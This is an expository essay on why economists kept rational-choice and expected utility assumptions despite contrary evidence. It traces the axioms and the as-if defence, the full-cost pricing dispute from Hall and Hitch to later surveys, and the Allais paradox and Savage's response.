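# Why rational-choice assumptions persisted in economics despite behavioral evidence

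## The rational-choice model and the explanations for its survival

The rational-choice model is the standard account in economics of how people make decisions. Its agent, who may represent a shopper, an investor or a whole firm, has consistent preferences and picks the available option that best satisfies them. When the results of a choice are uncertain, economists add expected utility theory, in which the value of a risky option is the probability-weighted sum of the utilities of its outcomes. Much of the theory of insurance, finance and games rests on these assumptions, as does much of economists' advice to governments.

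Prominent economics journals have published strong evidence against the rational-choice model since the 1950s. *Econometrica* published the French economist Maurice Allais's counterexample to expected utility theory in 1953, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published another, by Daniel Ellsberg, in 1961. In 1979, *Econometrica* published a catalogue of violations by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. That same year, the *American Economic Review* published an experiment by the economists David Grether and Charles Plott, who had set out to discredit a related finding from psychology but confirmed it instead.

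Two decades later, in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, Starmer (2000) reviewed the research that such results had prompted and said it arose because "the standard theory did not fit the facts." By then there were well over ten alternative theories. Yet according to Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, most economics courses still teach expected utility theory and its relatives, and applied economists still use them widely. An anomaly, meaning a repeatable finding that contradicts the accepted theory, does not by itself oblige anyone to drop the theory. The question is why economists kept the model even after they came to accept many of these findings as real.

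### From preferences to expected utility

The rational-choice model starts from a person's preferences and derives utility from them. If a person ranks a set of options consistently, an economist can assign each option a number, its utility, so that a preferred option always has the higher number. The economist can then describe the person as maximising utility. The person need not be selfish, since someone who would rather give money away than spend it on dinners also has a utility function. The numbers need not measure pleasure either. For choices without risk, they record only the order of the person's preferences.

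Risk calls for more than an order. Take a gamble with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and let u(x) be the utility of outcome x. The expected utility of the gamble is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* applies the formula to a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The choice therefore depends on the distances between utilities, and the theory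 needs some way to measure those distances.

Choices between gambles can be used to measure utility. *Decision Theory* (2015), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose the traveller can choose either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two cities, and the chance of Cardiff rises until the traveller has no preference. If that happens when the chance is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

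The same device lets the theory account for caution. If a person's utility from money is the square root of the amount in pounds, each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. An even chance of £100 or nothing then has expected utility 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is the utility of £25 for certain. This person would therefore take a certain £30 over the gamble, even though the gamble pays £50 on average. The theory can represent an attitude to risk only through the curve of the utility function.

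### Four axioms and what follows from them

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason for ranking gambles by this sum, rather than by, say, their worst outcome, that won economists over. They derived the sum from conditions on preferences, which they called axioms. Textbooks now usually state four axioms.

Completeness means that the person can compare any two gambles, judging either that one is better or that they are equally good. Stefánsson recalls in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that the game theorist Robert Aumann doubted this axiom even as an ideal, because it covers hypothetical gambles that nobody will ever face.

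Transitivity means that anyone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. The usual defence is that people who violate it can be made to lose money. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. She now has what she started with, less the payment, and a trader can repeat the cycle to take more from her.

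Under the continuity axiom, if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This implies that a small enough chance of even a terrible outcome is worth accepting for any gain. Many people object that they would not risk death for £10 at any odds. The standard reply is that they would cross a road to pick up a £10 note, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

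Most of the trouble has centred on the independence axiom. Under this axiom, a person who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble. The economist Paul Samuelson defended it with something like a coin toss. Suppose that on tails you get the same prize whichever option you chose. Then tails gives you no reason to choose one over the other, and you should decide by what happens on heads. Put this way, the axiom seems hard to reject, yet many people violate it in the choices that Allais devised. Starmer points out that independence gives the theory most of its empirical content, and that most of the alternatives relax it. The axiom was not in von Neumann and Morgenstern's own formulation. Samuelson and others proposed it a few years later, as Małecka (2019) notes in *The normative decision theory in economics*.

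A representation theorem connects these axioms to the formula. A person's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms if, and only if, there is a utility function such that the person always ranks a gamble with higher expected utility above one with lower. The proof starts by assigning utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. By continuity, every outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best in that gamble can serve as the outcome's utility. By independence, replacing each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble leaves the person no better or worse off. If only the final probabilities matter to the person (a further assumption, which some authors list as a fifth axiom), every lottery is equivalent to a single gamble between the best and the worst, in which the chance of the best is the probability-weighted sum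 of the prizes' utilities.

People have often read more into the theorem than it proves. It does not show that anyone's preferences satisfy the axioms, which is a matter for observation, or that they should, which is a matter for argument. Nor does it show that a person who can be represented as maximising expected utility actually has those utilities and acts on them. That requires a separate premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Reality Condition. Several philosophers reject this premise because the same person could also be represented as having different beliefs and failing to maximise expected utility. The theorem also provides no way to compare one person's utilities with another's, and it covers only gambles with known probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the approach to cases where people must supply their own probabilities, using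 an axiom much like independence.

Expected utility theory also leaves some room for interpretation in what counts as an outcome. If a person violates the independence axiom because losing a near-certain prize would hurt more than losing a long shot, a defender of the theory can relabel the first loss "£0 plus disappointment", and the inconsistency disappears. This description may even be right. But if defenders can relabel outcomes at will, they can make the theory fit any choice. Tests of the theory therefore depend on some prior agreement about what the outcomes are. In most experiments they are sums of money.

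### Description, advice and "as if"

Economists use expected utility theory both to describe how people choose and to prescribe how they ought to choose. Kahneman and Tversky opened their 1979 paper by observing that their colleagues had accepted it as a normative model and applied it widely as a descriptive one. An experiment in which most subjects break an axiom is evidence against the descriptive claim but not the normative one, just as common mistakes in long division are not evidence against arithmetic.

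The as-if defence lies between the two. It holds that a theory may be kept if people behave as if it were true, whatever goes on in their heads. Milton Friedman and Savage made this claim for expected utility in 1948, writing that "individuals behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility". Friedman extended it to economics at large in a 1953 essay. Moscati explains that an economist who takes this line need not believe that the utility function exists, and may openly treat it as a fiction. The defence protects the theory from evidence about how people think, such as interviews and brain scans, but not from evidence about what they choose.

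Treating utility as only a summary of what people choose is also hard to reconcile with giving advice. Stefánsson reports the objection that a policy analyst who recommends an option *because* it has the highest expected utility needs utilities that exist apart from the choices, since a summary of choices cannot also be a reason for choosing. Małecka challenges the normative reading on different grounds, arguing that the axioms may define what economists mean by "rational" but that a definition of rationality does not by itself tell anyone how to behave.

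Friedman and Savage tried to connect the axioms' appeal as norms to their accuracy as descriptions of behavior in a second paper, in 1952. They argued that the axioms are so appealing on reflection that few people would deliberately violate them, and that this is some evidence that people do not in fact violate them. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, points out that this argument needs another premise, that people rarely act against principles they accept. This is a psychological claim, and Friedman and Savage offered little evidence for it. Supporting it with a theory of how the mind works would have meant giving up the as-if approach.

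### Why the model might have survived

At least five explanations are worth testing, and more than one may be true. They predict different reactions from economists when an anomaly turns up.

Perhaps the model predicts well enough where economists need it to. On this view, laboratory choices are a poor guide to markets, where the stakes are higher, people have practice, and those who make mistakes lose money to those who do not. A variant holds that individuals may not follow expected utility theory, but organisations do because of their routines. Equitable Growth (2014) includes this variant in a list of economists' positions and calls it "very amusing". The explanation would be stronger if anomalies shrank with experience and higher stakes, or if the standard model forecast market data at least as well as its rivals. Errors that persist outside the laboratory and lean in one direction would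 count against it, because they do not tend to cancel out across a crowd as random errors do. Starmer thinks it fair to excuse a theory of behaviour for being wrong some of the time, but the recorded violations are predictable.

Expected utility theory also faces a purely arithmetical difficulty, which the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000 and Stefánsson sets out. Turning down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 seems like ordinary caution. But someone who would turn it down at any level of wealth, and who maximises expected utility, must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum at all. The theory can explain her caution only by the falling value of extra money, and a fall steep enough to matter over $100 makes very large sums almost worthless, so no single utility function can fit both her small bets and a reasonable attitude to large ones.

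Another possible explanation is tractability, the ease with which a model can be solved, estimated or combined with other models. In the expected utility formula, probabilities enter only as weights, and a single curve describes a person's entire attitude to risk. Starmer says this simplicity makes the theory "such a powerful and tractable modeling tool". If tractability explains the model's survival, economists choosing between two amendments that fit the data equally well would adopt the one that leaves their equations solvable. They would also become more willing to accept a rival model when better methods made it easier to use. The explanation would be weaker if economists passed over an amendment that was simple to use, or took on much harder mathematics to keep the agent rational.

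Another possible explanation is that no rival is as general, although Starmer's count shows that rivals were never scarce. Expected utility theory is the primary theory of choice in game theory, finance and the study of markets where one side knows more than the other, as Małecka notes, and economists rely on it for microfoundations, the derivation of economy-wide relations from assumptions about individual choice. A theory that explains gambling but not bargaining or inflation cannot replace it in all these uses. Generality is distinct from tractability, since a broad theory may be impossible to solve and a narrow one may be simple. The explanation gains support if each rival accounts only for its own family of findings. It loses support if economists have not adopted an available rival of comparable reach, or if they keep the old model even within a single field where a narrow rival would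 do.

The model may also have survived because it serves as a standard of good choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports that scholars no longer generally take expected utility theory to be descriptively adequate, while support for it as a norm remains widespread. Stefánsson writes that the dominant view among economists still seems to be that it has no serious challenger as a norm. If this explains the model's survival, we would expect economists to respond to failed predictions by reclassifying the behaviour as a mistake, and to judge even descriptive theories by how reasonable their axioms sound. Starmer (2005), in *Normative notions in descriptive dialogues*, argues that a prior commitment to such axioms did partly shape the field. But this explanation only gives economists a reason to keep the model for advice and for measuring how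 far people fall short of the standard, not for forecasts. If they hold on to it just as firmly where nobody is giving advice, there must be another reason.

The last explanation is that journals, graduate training and status within the profession protect the model, because economists have built careers on it and teach their students that it is what makes an argument economic. The publications of 1953 to 1979 rule out the simplest version of this explanation, in which editors suppress contrary evidence. It remains possible that editors published the anomalies while economists went on teaching, refereeing and hiring as before. This version would be supported if economists received equally good evidence differently depending on whether an economist or a psychologist produced it, or if opinion shifted when a generation retired rather than when new data arrived. Rapid acceptance of an outsider's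 model, once it proved useful, would be evidence against it.

Institutional protection and tractability are hard to distinguish as explanations for the model's survival. Moscati observes that the best-known behavioural models, including prospect theory, still treat choice as the maximisation of something, while models in the tradition of Herbert Simon replace maximising with simple rules of thumb. If economists welcomed the first kind and ignored the second, they may have been loyal to their discipline's way of arguing, or they may have already known how to solve maximisation problems. Cases where only one explanation applies are more informative, for instance if economists could easily have used a model but ignored it because of what it implied about their discipline.

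## Full-cost pricing: managers who said they did not maximise

The first large dispute over evidence against the rational-choice model concerned firms. By the 1930s economists had a standard account of pricing, marginalism, in which a firm seeks the highest profit it can get. It raises output as long as one more unit adds more to its revenue (marginal revenue) than to its costs (marginal cost), and stops where the two are equal. For a firm with some power over its price, a formula from Joan Robinson's analysis of monopoly expresses the same condition:

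(P − MC) / P = 1/e

Here P is the price, MC is marginal cost, and e is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage of sales the firm loses when it raises its price by one per cent. If marginal cost is £10 and e is 2, the best price is £20. If customers are more sensitive to price and e is 4, the best price is £13.33. Rent and other overheads do not appear in the formula, because the firm pays them whatever price it sets.

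### What businessmen told the economists

In 1936 economists at Oxford formed a group to ask businessmen how they ran their firms. They sent out questionnaires, then invited the businessmen to Oxford to discuss the answers (Altomonte, Barattieri and Basu, 2015, *Average-cost pricing*). Two members, Robert Hall and Charles Hitch, published the findings on pricing in 1939. Their paper, which 宮坂 (Miyasaka) later translated into Japanese in *フル・コスト・プリンシプル研究（2）*, covered 33 manufacturers, three retailers and two builders. Hall and Hitch warned that the sample was very small and consisted mostly of manufacturers. They had also met many of the businessmen through personal introductions, and suspected that these men were abler than average.

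Most of the firms described much the same procedure. They took the direct cost of a unit, mainly labour and materials, added a percentage for overheads, and then added a conventional percentage for profit, often 10. Hall and Hitch called this pricing at "full cost". Suppose the direct cost is £10 and the firm adds 50% for overheads and 10% for profit. Full cost is then £15 and the price is £16.50. If the direct cost is also the marginal cost, Robinson's formula gives that price only when the elasticity of demand is about 2.5. Hall and Hitch also concluded that the rule would maximise profits only by accident.

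Twelve of the 38 firms said they always charged full cost, and 15 said they normally did. Three more, all in textiles, accepted the rule in principle but could not keep to it in a long depression. Only two of these 30 firms would charge more than full cost in an exceptional boom, though 12 would charge less if trade got very bad. Many businessmen thought the full-cost price was the one they ought to charge, and eight had something like a moral objection to selling below cost. Most were vague about the elasticity of demand for their products, and many had never tried to estimate it. They said they could not know what customers wanted or how rivals would react.

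In the United States, the Princeton economist Richard Lester attacked marginalism's account of employment. A profit-maximising firm should normally hire fewer workers when labour becomes more expensive. But after a minimum wage raised relative labour costs in the South around 1940, employment in some of the affected industries grew more there than in the North. Lester surveyed Southern employers (58, according to Altomonte and colleagues) and published the results in 1946. Their most common response to higher relative costs was to make production more efficient, followed by labour-saving machinery, a stronger sales effort, and changes to prices or product quality. Cutting output and employment came last. *The Marginalist Controversy* (Mongin 1997) explains that Lester also found the most common response awkward for the theory, because a firm that can become more efficient when wages rise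 must have been passing up profits before.

Neither survey was strong evidence by itself. Thirty-eight firms found through introductions to Oxford dons cannot represent British industry, and other changes around 1940 could have raised employment in the South. But the two surveys used different questions in different countries, and both cast doubt on the same theory.

### Machlup's reply

The economist Fritz Machlup answered both surveys later in 1946, in the *American Economic Review*. He objected that questionnaires produce unrepresentative samples, and that the answers are ambiguous, partly because economists and businessmen use words differently. He also argued that the evidence counted at most against the simplest textbook model, of short-run profit maximisation under perfect competition, and that other marginalist models could accommodate it. For example, a cartel might use a shared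 mark-up to keep its members in line, or a firm might use it as a rough guide to the elasticity of demand.

Machlup's best-remembered argument was an analogy with driving. A theory of overtaking would include the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the acceleration available, but a real driver simply judges whether there is room to pass. Machlup (1967) says in *Theories of the Firm* that he meant to show that an economist's model can explain what happens even if people do not perform its calculations. By the same reasoning, a manager who cannot define marginal cost may still set a price close to the one that maximises profit.

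The driving analogy shows that managers could maximise profit without consciously calculating how, but it gives little reason to think they do. A driver who misjudges a gap finds out at once, whereas a manager who charges £16.50 when £20 would be best sees a healthy profit and never sees the larger one. Hall and Hitch's businessmen had also described a rule that differed from profit maximisation in substance as well as wording, since under it a change in demand does not alter the price unless costs change too.

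Machlup also held that the theory could predict the direction textile prices would move if wages rose, but not the price of cotton textiles or what one company would charge. Mongin points out that this does not answer Lester's evidence, which was partly about the direction employment moved after a wage increase. Machlup added that the simple model suits industries with many competing firms, and that markets with few sellers need a richer one. This restriction excludes much of Hall and Hitch's evidence, because only 13 of their 38 firms belonged to industries with large numbers of sellers, according to Heflebower (1955) in *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices*.

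Heflebower's paper, first presented at a conference in the early 1950s, settled the matter for most American economists. He argued that demand influences full-cost prices through the margin. Firms choose a margin that experience and their rivals' conduct allow, and depart from it when they must. General Motors, for instance, calculated an elaborate full-cost price for its cars but generally charged less. If margins shrink when customers become more sensitive to price, a firm using the rule of thumb may set a price close to the one Robinson's formula gives.

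Heflebower showed that margins moved roughly with the business cycle, which Mongin considers good empirical work for its time. But Robinson's formula predicts how large the margin should be at each elasticity of demand, and Heflebower did not try to test this, even roughly. He showed that demand mattered somewhat and counted this in favour of the theory.

### Survival of the profitable

In 1950 Armen Alchian proposed a defence that did not depend on managers' judgement and accepted that they lack the knowledge to maximise profit. When the future is uncertain, each action could lead to a range of profits, so nobody can follow the instruction to "maximise profit". Firms arrive at their practices by calculation, imitation or luck. Those that make profits survive and others copy them, while those that make losses close. An economist who knows which practices are profitable can therefore predict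 which will become common, without knowing how any manager thinks.

Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving would be on that road, and an observer might credit their drivers with foresight. If the petrol then moved to another road, the traffic would move too, although no driver had changed course. Alchian thought conventional mark-ups could have arisen in a similar way, as habits copied from successful firms.

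This argument depends on conditions that may not hold. Alchian himself stressed that a firm needs only some profit to survive, not the maximum. If every firm in a trade adds 10 per cent to its costs, competition cannot eliminate the habit, because no firm is using a better one. Sidney Winter pointed out in 1964 that profitable behaviour must also persist and spread. A firm that chose well by luck has to keep choosing the same way, and it has to grow at the expense of others before conditions change. Selection will be weak where few firms compete or where they have agreed on prices, as some of the firms Hall and Hitch studied had. The argument also does not apply to households, because bad budgeting does not remove them from the market.

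### Friedman's test and Simon's objection

Friedman's 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* set out the as-if defence. Hausman (2007), who reprints it in *The Philosophy of Economics*, calls it the most influential work on economic methodology of the twentieth century. Friedman held that the task of economics as a science is to predict the consequences of changes in circumstances, so economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the things it is meant to explain. Because every useful theory simplifies, he argued, descriptively inaccurate assumptions alone are no reason to reject one. An expert billiard player does not solve equations, but a model that assumes he does will predict his shots well. Friedman thought questionnaires might suggest new hypotheses about firms but were "almost entirely useless" for testing them. To explain why firms would act as if they maximised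 profit, he used a selection argument much like Alchian's.

Friedman was surely right that a theory may leave things out, but his standard requires someone to check its predictions, and in this dispute his side mostly had not. In a note, he acknowledged that Lester had cited evidence of the right kind, on how employment responded to minimum-wage laws in the United States and to the Papen plan in Germany. He wrote that only one of the other papers in the exchange, a brief comment by George Stigler, mentioned it.

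Hausman makes a different objection by comparing a theory to a used car. A buyer who knew how the car would perform on every future journey would not need to look at the engine, but buyers have only a short test drive to go on, so they look under the bonnet. Economists likewise want to use their theories in untested conditions, such as under a new tax, and false assumptions are a warning that a theory may fail there.

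Herbert Simon, who wanted economists to study how firms actually decide, replied to Friedman at a symposium in 1962. He reduced the theory to two premises and a conclusion: businessmen want to maximise profits, they can and do work out how, and prices and quantities therefore settle at the levels that maximise the profits of the firms in the market. Friedman held that false premises do no harm if the conclusion is true, but Simon answered that nobody had observed whether it was. To check, an economist would have to know a firm's most profitable price, which is as hard for the economist to discover as for the firm. Support for the conclusion must therefore come from the premises, and the evidence was heavily against the claim that businessmen can do the calculation. Simon thought the selection argument failed for the same reason, since nobody can identify the profit-maximisers to see whether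 they are the ones that survive.

Simon's objection is stronger against claims about the level of prices than against claims about changes in them, because an economist can see whether a tax raised a price without knowing the ideal price. But correctly predicting such a change supports the rational-choice model only if irrational people would have behaved differently.

### Demand curves without rational buyers

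In 1962 Gary Becker, an economist at Columbia University, showed that market demand can fall as the price rises even if consumers choose at random. For example, if each consumer has an income of 100 to spend on two goods and the first costs 1, each can buy anything from 0 to 100 units of it. Consumers who choose at random among the combinations that use up their income (their budget line), with every point equally likely, buy 50 units on average. If the price rises to 2, nobody can buy more than 50 units, and the average falls to 25. Average demand is income divided by twice the price, so the demand curve slopes down. Any one person may buy more at the higher price, but these random differences average out in a large crowd.

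Some of this fall occurs because the higher price leaves people poorer, but the result holds without that effect. If the second good also costs 1, people start with an average of 50 units of each. After the first good's price doubles, that combination costs 150. If everyone receives enough extra income to afford it, random choosers can buy up to 75 units of the first good and buy 37.5 on average, still fewer than 50. The higher price changes which combinations people can afford, regardless of how they choose. Becker extended the argument to people who stick to their habits as long as they can afford them, and to firms that choose at random but have to cover their costs.

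Becker meant this as a defence of economics, since evidence that individuals are irrational would not overturn the law of demand. But it also means that a downward-sloping demand curve is not evidence that buyers are rational. More detailed data can distinguish the two models. Becker's random consumers spend on average half their income on each good, whatever the prices, so a rise in the price of tea would never lead them to buy more coffee, while rational consumers might well switch.

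Economists normally read the height of a demand curve as the value buyers place on another unit, and use it to estimate who gains from a tax cut or a new bridge. If buyers choose at random, as Becker's argument allows, their choices do not reveal that value. An economist who uses the argument to defend a sales forecast therefore cannot use the same curve to measure welfare.

Israel Kirzner objected that Becker took prices as given, without explaining how irrational people would arrive at them. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder gave a partial answer in 1993, using computer programs they called zero-intelligence traders. The programs traded in a double auction, where buyers announce bids, sellers announce offers, and a deal takes place when the two meet. Each buyer had a private value for the good and each seller had a private cost, but the programs chose their bids and offers at random. When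 Gode and Sunder barred the programs from trading at a loss, the programs captured nearly 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did in the same markets. Without that restriction, they captured much less, and prices did not tend to settle.

The experiment suggests that a market's rules can produce many of the results that economists attribute to its participants. But the restriction on losses matters, and it is itself a small piece of sensible behaviour, whether the trader or the market imposes it. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten later showed that prices among such traders approach the competitive level only when the supply and demand curves have suitable shapes. A double auction also differs greatly from the markets that Hall and Hitch studied, where a manufacturer announces a price and waits for orders, so the firm's own pricing rule has much more influence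 on the outcome.

### Pricing surveys after the dispute

By about 1955 most economists in Britain and the United States had sided with marginalism, although no one had run a decisive test. Mongin and Hausman have since compared this reaction with the reception of preference reversals, a laboratory anomaly from psychology. In his chapter *Friedman's 1953 essay and the marginalist controversy*, in a 2009 volume edited by Uskali Mäki, Roger Backhouse gives Friedman's essay a major role in the outcome.

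The weakness of the alternative also helped the assumption of profit maximisation survive. The full-cost rule gives a price only once the firm has chosen a margin, and its supporters had no agreed theory of how firms choose one. Hall and Hitch suggested that a price, once set, tends to stay put because a firm expects its rivals to match a price cut but not a price rise, so it would gain few customers by cutting and lose many by raising. Mongin notes that this explanation works only if the firm is trying to maximise profit and knows something about its demand, which Hall and Hitch had denied. Friedman had a similar complaint about the economist R. A. Gordon. Gordon described an "irresistible tendency" to price at average cost but allowed firms to charge less when competition was strong and more when demand was strong, and Friedman asked what evidence could contradict such a claim.

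When defenders of maximisation widened the firm's goals, they risked making the theory fit any behaviour, as relabelling outcomes can do in expected utility theory. Machlup conceded in 1967 that some marginalists had begun to include managers' other aims alongside money profits. *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory* (Hodgson 2012) concludes that experiments can refute the claim that people maximise a stated payoff, but not the claim that they maximise utility. Machlup himself preferred to keep money profits as the goal wherever competition was effective. He openly defended this on grounds of tractability, saying that the gain in simplicity outweighed the loss in accuracy.

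Later surveys kept finding what Hall and Hitch had found. In 1983 the accounting scholars Vijay Govindarajan and Robert Anthony reported that 83 per cent of 500 large American companies used some form of full-cost pricing. Altomonte and colleagues say that economists did not discuss the result. *Asking About Prices*, a 1998 book by Alan Blinder and three colleagues, received more attention. Its interviewers described twelve theories of why prices are slow to change to managers at 200 American firms and asked which ones fitted their own firm. The idea that prices follow costs with a delay came second. The managers' answers also implied that only about a tenth of output came from firms whose marginal costs rose with production, although textbooks usually draw marginal cost as rising. European central banks then ran their own pricing surveys.

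The survey by Altomonte and colleagues covered more than 14,000 firms in seven European countries, which answers the old complaint about small samples. About three quarters of the firms that set their own prices said they added a margin to total cost. The share was 72 per cent among firms with 10 to 19 employees and 74 per cent among those with 250 or more. If competition were eliminating this practice, one might expect it to be rarer among firms that had grown large, though size is only a rough sign of success. The firms also named customers' price sensitivity as one of the main influences on their margins, which supports Heflebower.

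The economist Gregory Mankiw told a Princeton audience in 2011 that economists a century later would not find they had been wrong about firms equating marginal revenue with marginal cost. Altomonte and colleagues took the surveys more seriously, but they too explained full-cost pricing as a form of maximisation. In their model, a firm maximises profit while keeping its risk of bankruptcy below a limit, and it prices at average cost when that limit binds. When a fall in productivity makes the limit bind, output and consumption in the model respond a third more strongly than if firms always priced from marginal cost.

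## The Allais paradox: from a failed prediction to a standard of good choice

The dispute over pricing concerned firms, and competition might at least drive firms that choose badly out of business. Individuals who choose badly between lotteries face no such pressure, so economists who wanted to apply expected utility theory to them needed another reason to believe it. Around 1950, several leading economists settled on the idea that the theory's axioms describe how a sensible person ought to choose. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais challenged that idea with a pair of choices in which many sensible people break the axioms.

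### Samuelson's conversion

Paul Samuelson of MIT was at first a severe critic of expected utility theory. He wrote three papers attacking von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms between mid-April and early May 1950, according to *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati, 2016). Samuelson thought the theory was a simple approximation that rational people had no duty to follow. He also disliked Friedman and Savage's 1948 use of it to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They had drawn a utility curve that flattens as money increases, which implies caution, and then steepens, which implies gambling. Samuelson replied that Dostoyevsky had as much to teach about gambling as Pascal.

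Samuelson changed his mind while exchanging letters with Savage, Friedman and Jacob Marschak, a leading member of the Cowles Commission for Research in Economics. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a short summary of Moscati's history, quotes the sentence from Savage that finally persuaded him. Savage wrote that "any sane preferer" would choose one action over another if it never leads to a worse result and in some event leads to a better one.

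If a "result" can itself be a gamble, this sentence leads to the independence axiom by the coin-toss argument that Samuelson later used to defend it. Allais rejected that argument's assumption that a prize on heads is worth the same to you whatever you would have got on tails.

Samuelson (1952) defended expected utility theory in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, published in *Econometrica* in October 1952, and by then he was one of its firmest supporters. Friedman and Armen Alchian supported the theory because they thought it was simple and described behaviour well, and they could cite an early experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee. Samuelson, Marschak and Savage accepted it as a standard of good choice but doubted that it described people accurately. Moscati (2024), in *Ellsberg 1961*, concludes that most economists and decision theorists had accepted the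 theory on one ground or the other by the early 1950s. Evidence against one ground would therefore not sway the many supporters who relied on the other.

### The Paris conference

In May 1952 the French national research centre, the CNRS, held a six-day conference in Paris on the economics of risk. Nearly all the Americans there defended expected utility. The main opponents were Allais and two other Frenchmen, Massé and Morlat, all trained as engineers.

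*The Allais paradox* (Mongin 2019) reviews the proceedings and finds that hardly anyone defended the theory as a description of behaviour. Marschak said early on that it was too rigid for that purpose. Savage presented his axioms as principles that nobody would want to break deliberately, and claimed only that people sometimes act on them. Samuelson called the theory "rather insignificant" as an account of real behaviour and said he would defend its normative interest. Only Friedman kept trying to bring the discussion back to facts, without much success. Allais was delighted with Samuelson's statement because he wanted to discuss whether a rational person should follow the theory.

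The French side attacked with counterexamples as well as mathematics. In one from Morlat, the first option is a 1% chance of the guillotine, a 49% chance of 1,000 francs and a 50% chance of 2,000. The second is a 2% chance of the guillotine, a 48% chance of 1,000 francs and a 50% chance of a million. Morlat said that many reasonable people take the first option, but that they choose the chance of a million when the risks of execution are 49% and 50%, because the two dangers then seem much the same. Together, these choices violate expected utility theory.

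Allais's famous example does not appear in the record of the discussions. Historians think he first tried it on Savage at a private lunch during the conference. He wrote it up that summer and published it in 1953.

### Two choices and a contradiction

Here are Allais's options, with his prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs scaled down to 1 million and 5 million. In *A history of the Allais paradox*, Heukelom (2014) puts the value of 100 million francs at roughly $285,000, using the exchange rate that Savage assumed.

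| Option | Chance of 5 million | Chance of 1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0 | 90% |

The first choice is between A and B, and the second is between C and D. Allais expected a very prudent person to choose A, since it makes a fortune certain, and then D, since both options in the second pair will probably pay nothing and D offers five times as much for a slightly smaller chance. With u(x) as the utility of x million, those choices imply:

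A over B: u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

D over C: 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.11u(1) < 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

No utility function satisfies both lines. It makes no difference how cautious the person is or how much she values money.

The axiom that fails is independence, which can be shown with a gamble L that gives a 10/11 chance of 5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. B is an 11% chance of L together with an 89% chance of 1 million, and D is an 11% chance of L together with an 89% chance of nothing. A and C can be split in the same way, with a sure million in place of L. Both decisions are therefore between a sure million and L, and they differ only in what happens the other 89% of the time. Under the independence axiom, that outcome should not affect the choice, because it is the same for both options within each pair. Someone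 who prefers the million to L should choose A and C, and someone who prefers L should choose B and D.

The contradiction could also come from the splitting step, which assumes that people regard an 11% chance of L as the same thing as a 10% chance of 5 million with an extra 1% chance of nothing. Most theorists have still blamed independence. Mongin thinks their most influential reason may have been that rival theories are easier to develop mathematically if they keep the splitting assumption. If so, tractability helped decide which axiom the evidence counted against.

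### Savage's second thoughts

Savage gave the answers Allais wanted, choosing A and then D. He described the episode in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), using prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million, and explained why he had changed his mind. He imagined each option as a set of payments attached to 100 numbered lottery tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
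| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| D | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

If the ticket drawn is numbered from 12 to 100, A and B pay the same amount, and so do C and D. For tickets 1 to 11, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Savage found that he preferred the sure $500,000 on those tickets, so he kept A, switched from D to C, and regarded the switch as the correction of an error.

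This move turned a failed prediction into a mistake by the person choosing. But Savage held that the axioms have authority only because people accept them on reflection. When the theory seems to lead someone astray, that person has to decide whether to keep their first impression or follow the theory. Savage, who had built the theory, chose to follow it.

In a 1952 publication, Friedman and Savage argued that people probably obey the axioms because few would deliberately break them. Savage's lunch with Allais was awkward for this argument, because Savage broke the independence axiom without noticing, even though he accepted the principle behind it.

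The Norwegian economist Ole Hagen pointed out in 1972 that Allais had specified only probabilities, and that Savage had chosen a convenient way to assign the prizes to tickets. If D's ten winning tickets are numbers 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11, the chances are the same but the two decisions no longer match ticket by ticket. A person who cares only about probabilities can still reason as Savage did, because they should be indifferent between the two layouts of D. But Savage's argument then needs the extra premise that the layout doesn't matter. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests moving the whole debate from independence to this premise and to transitivity.

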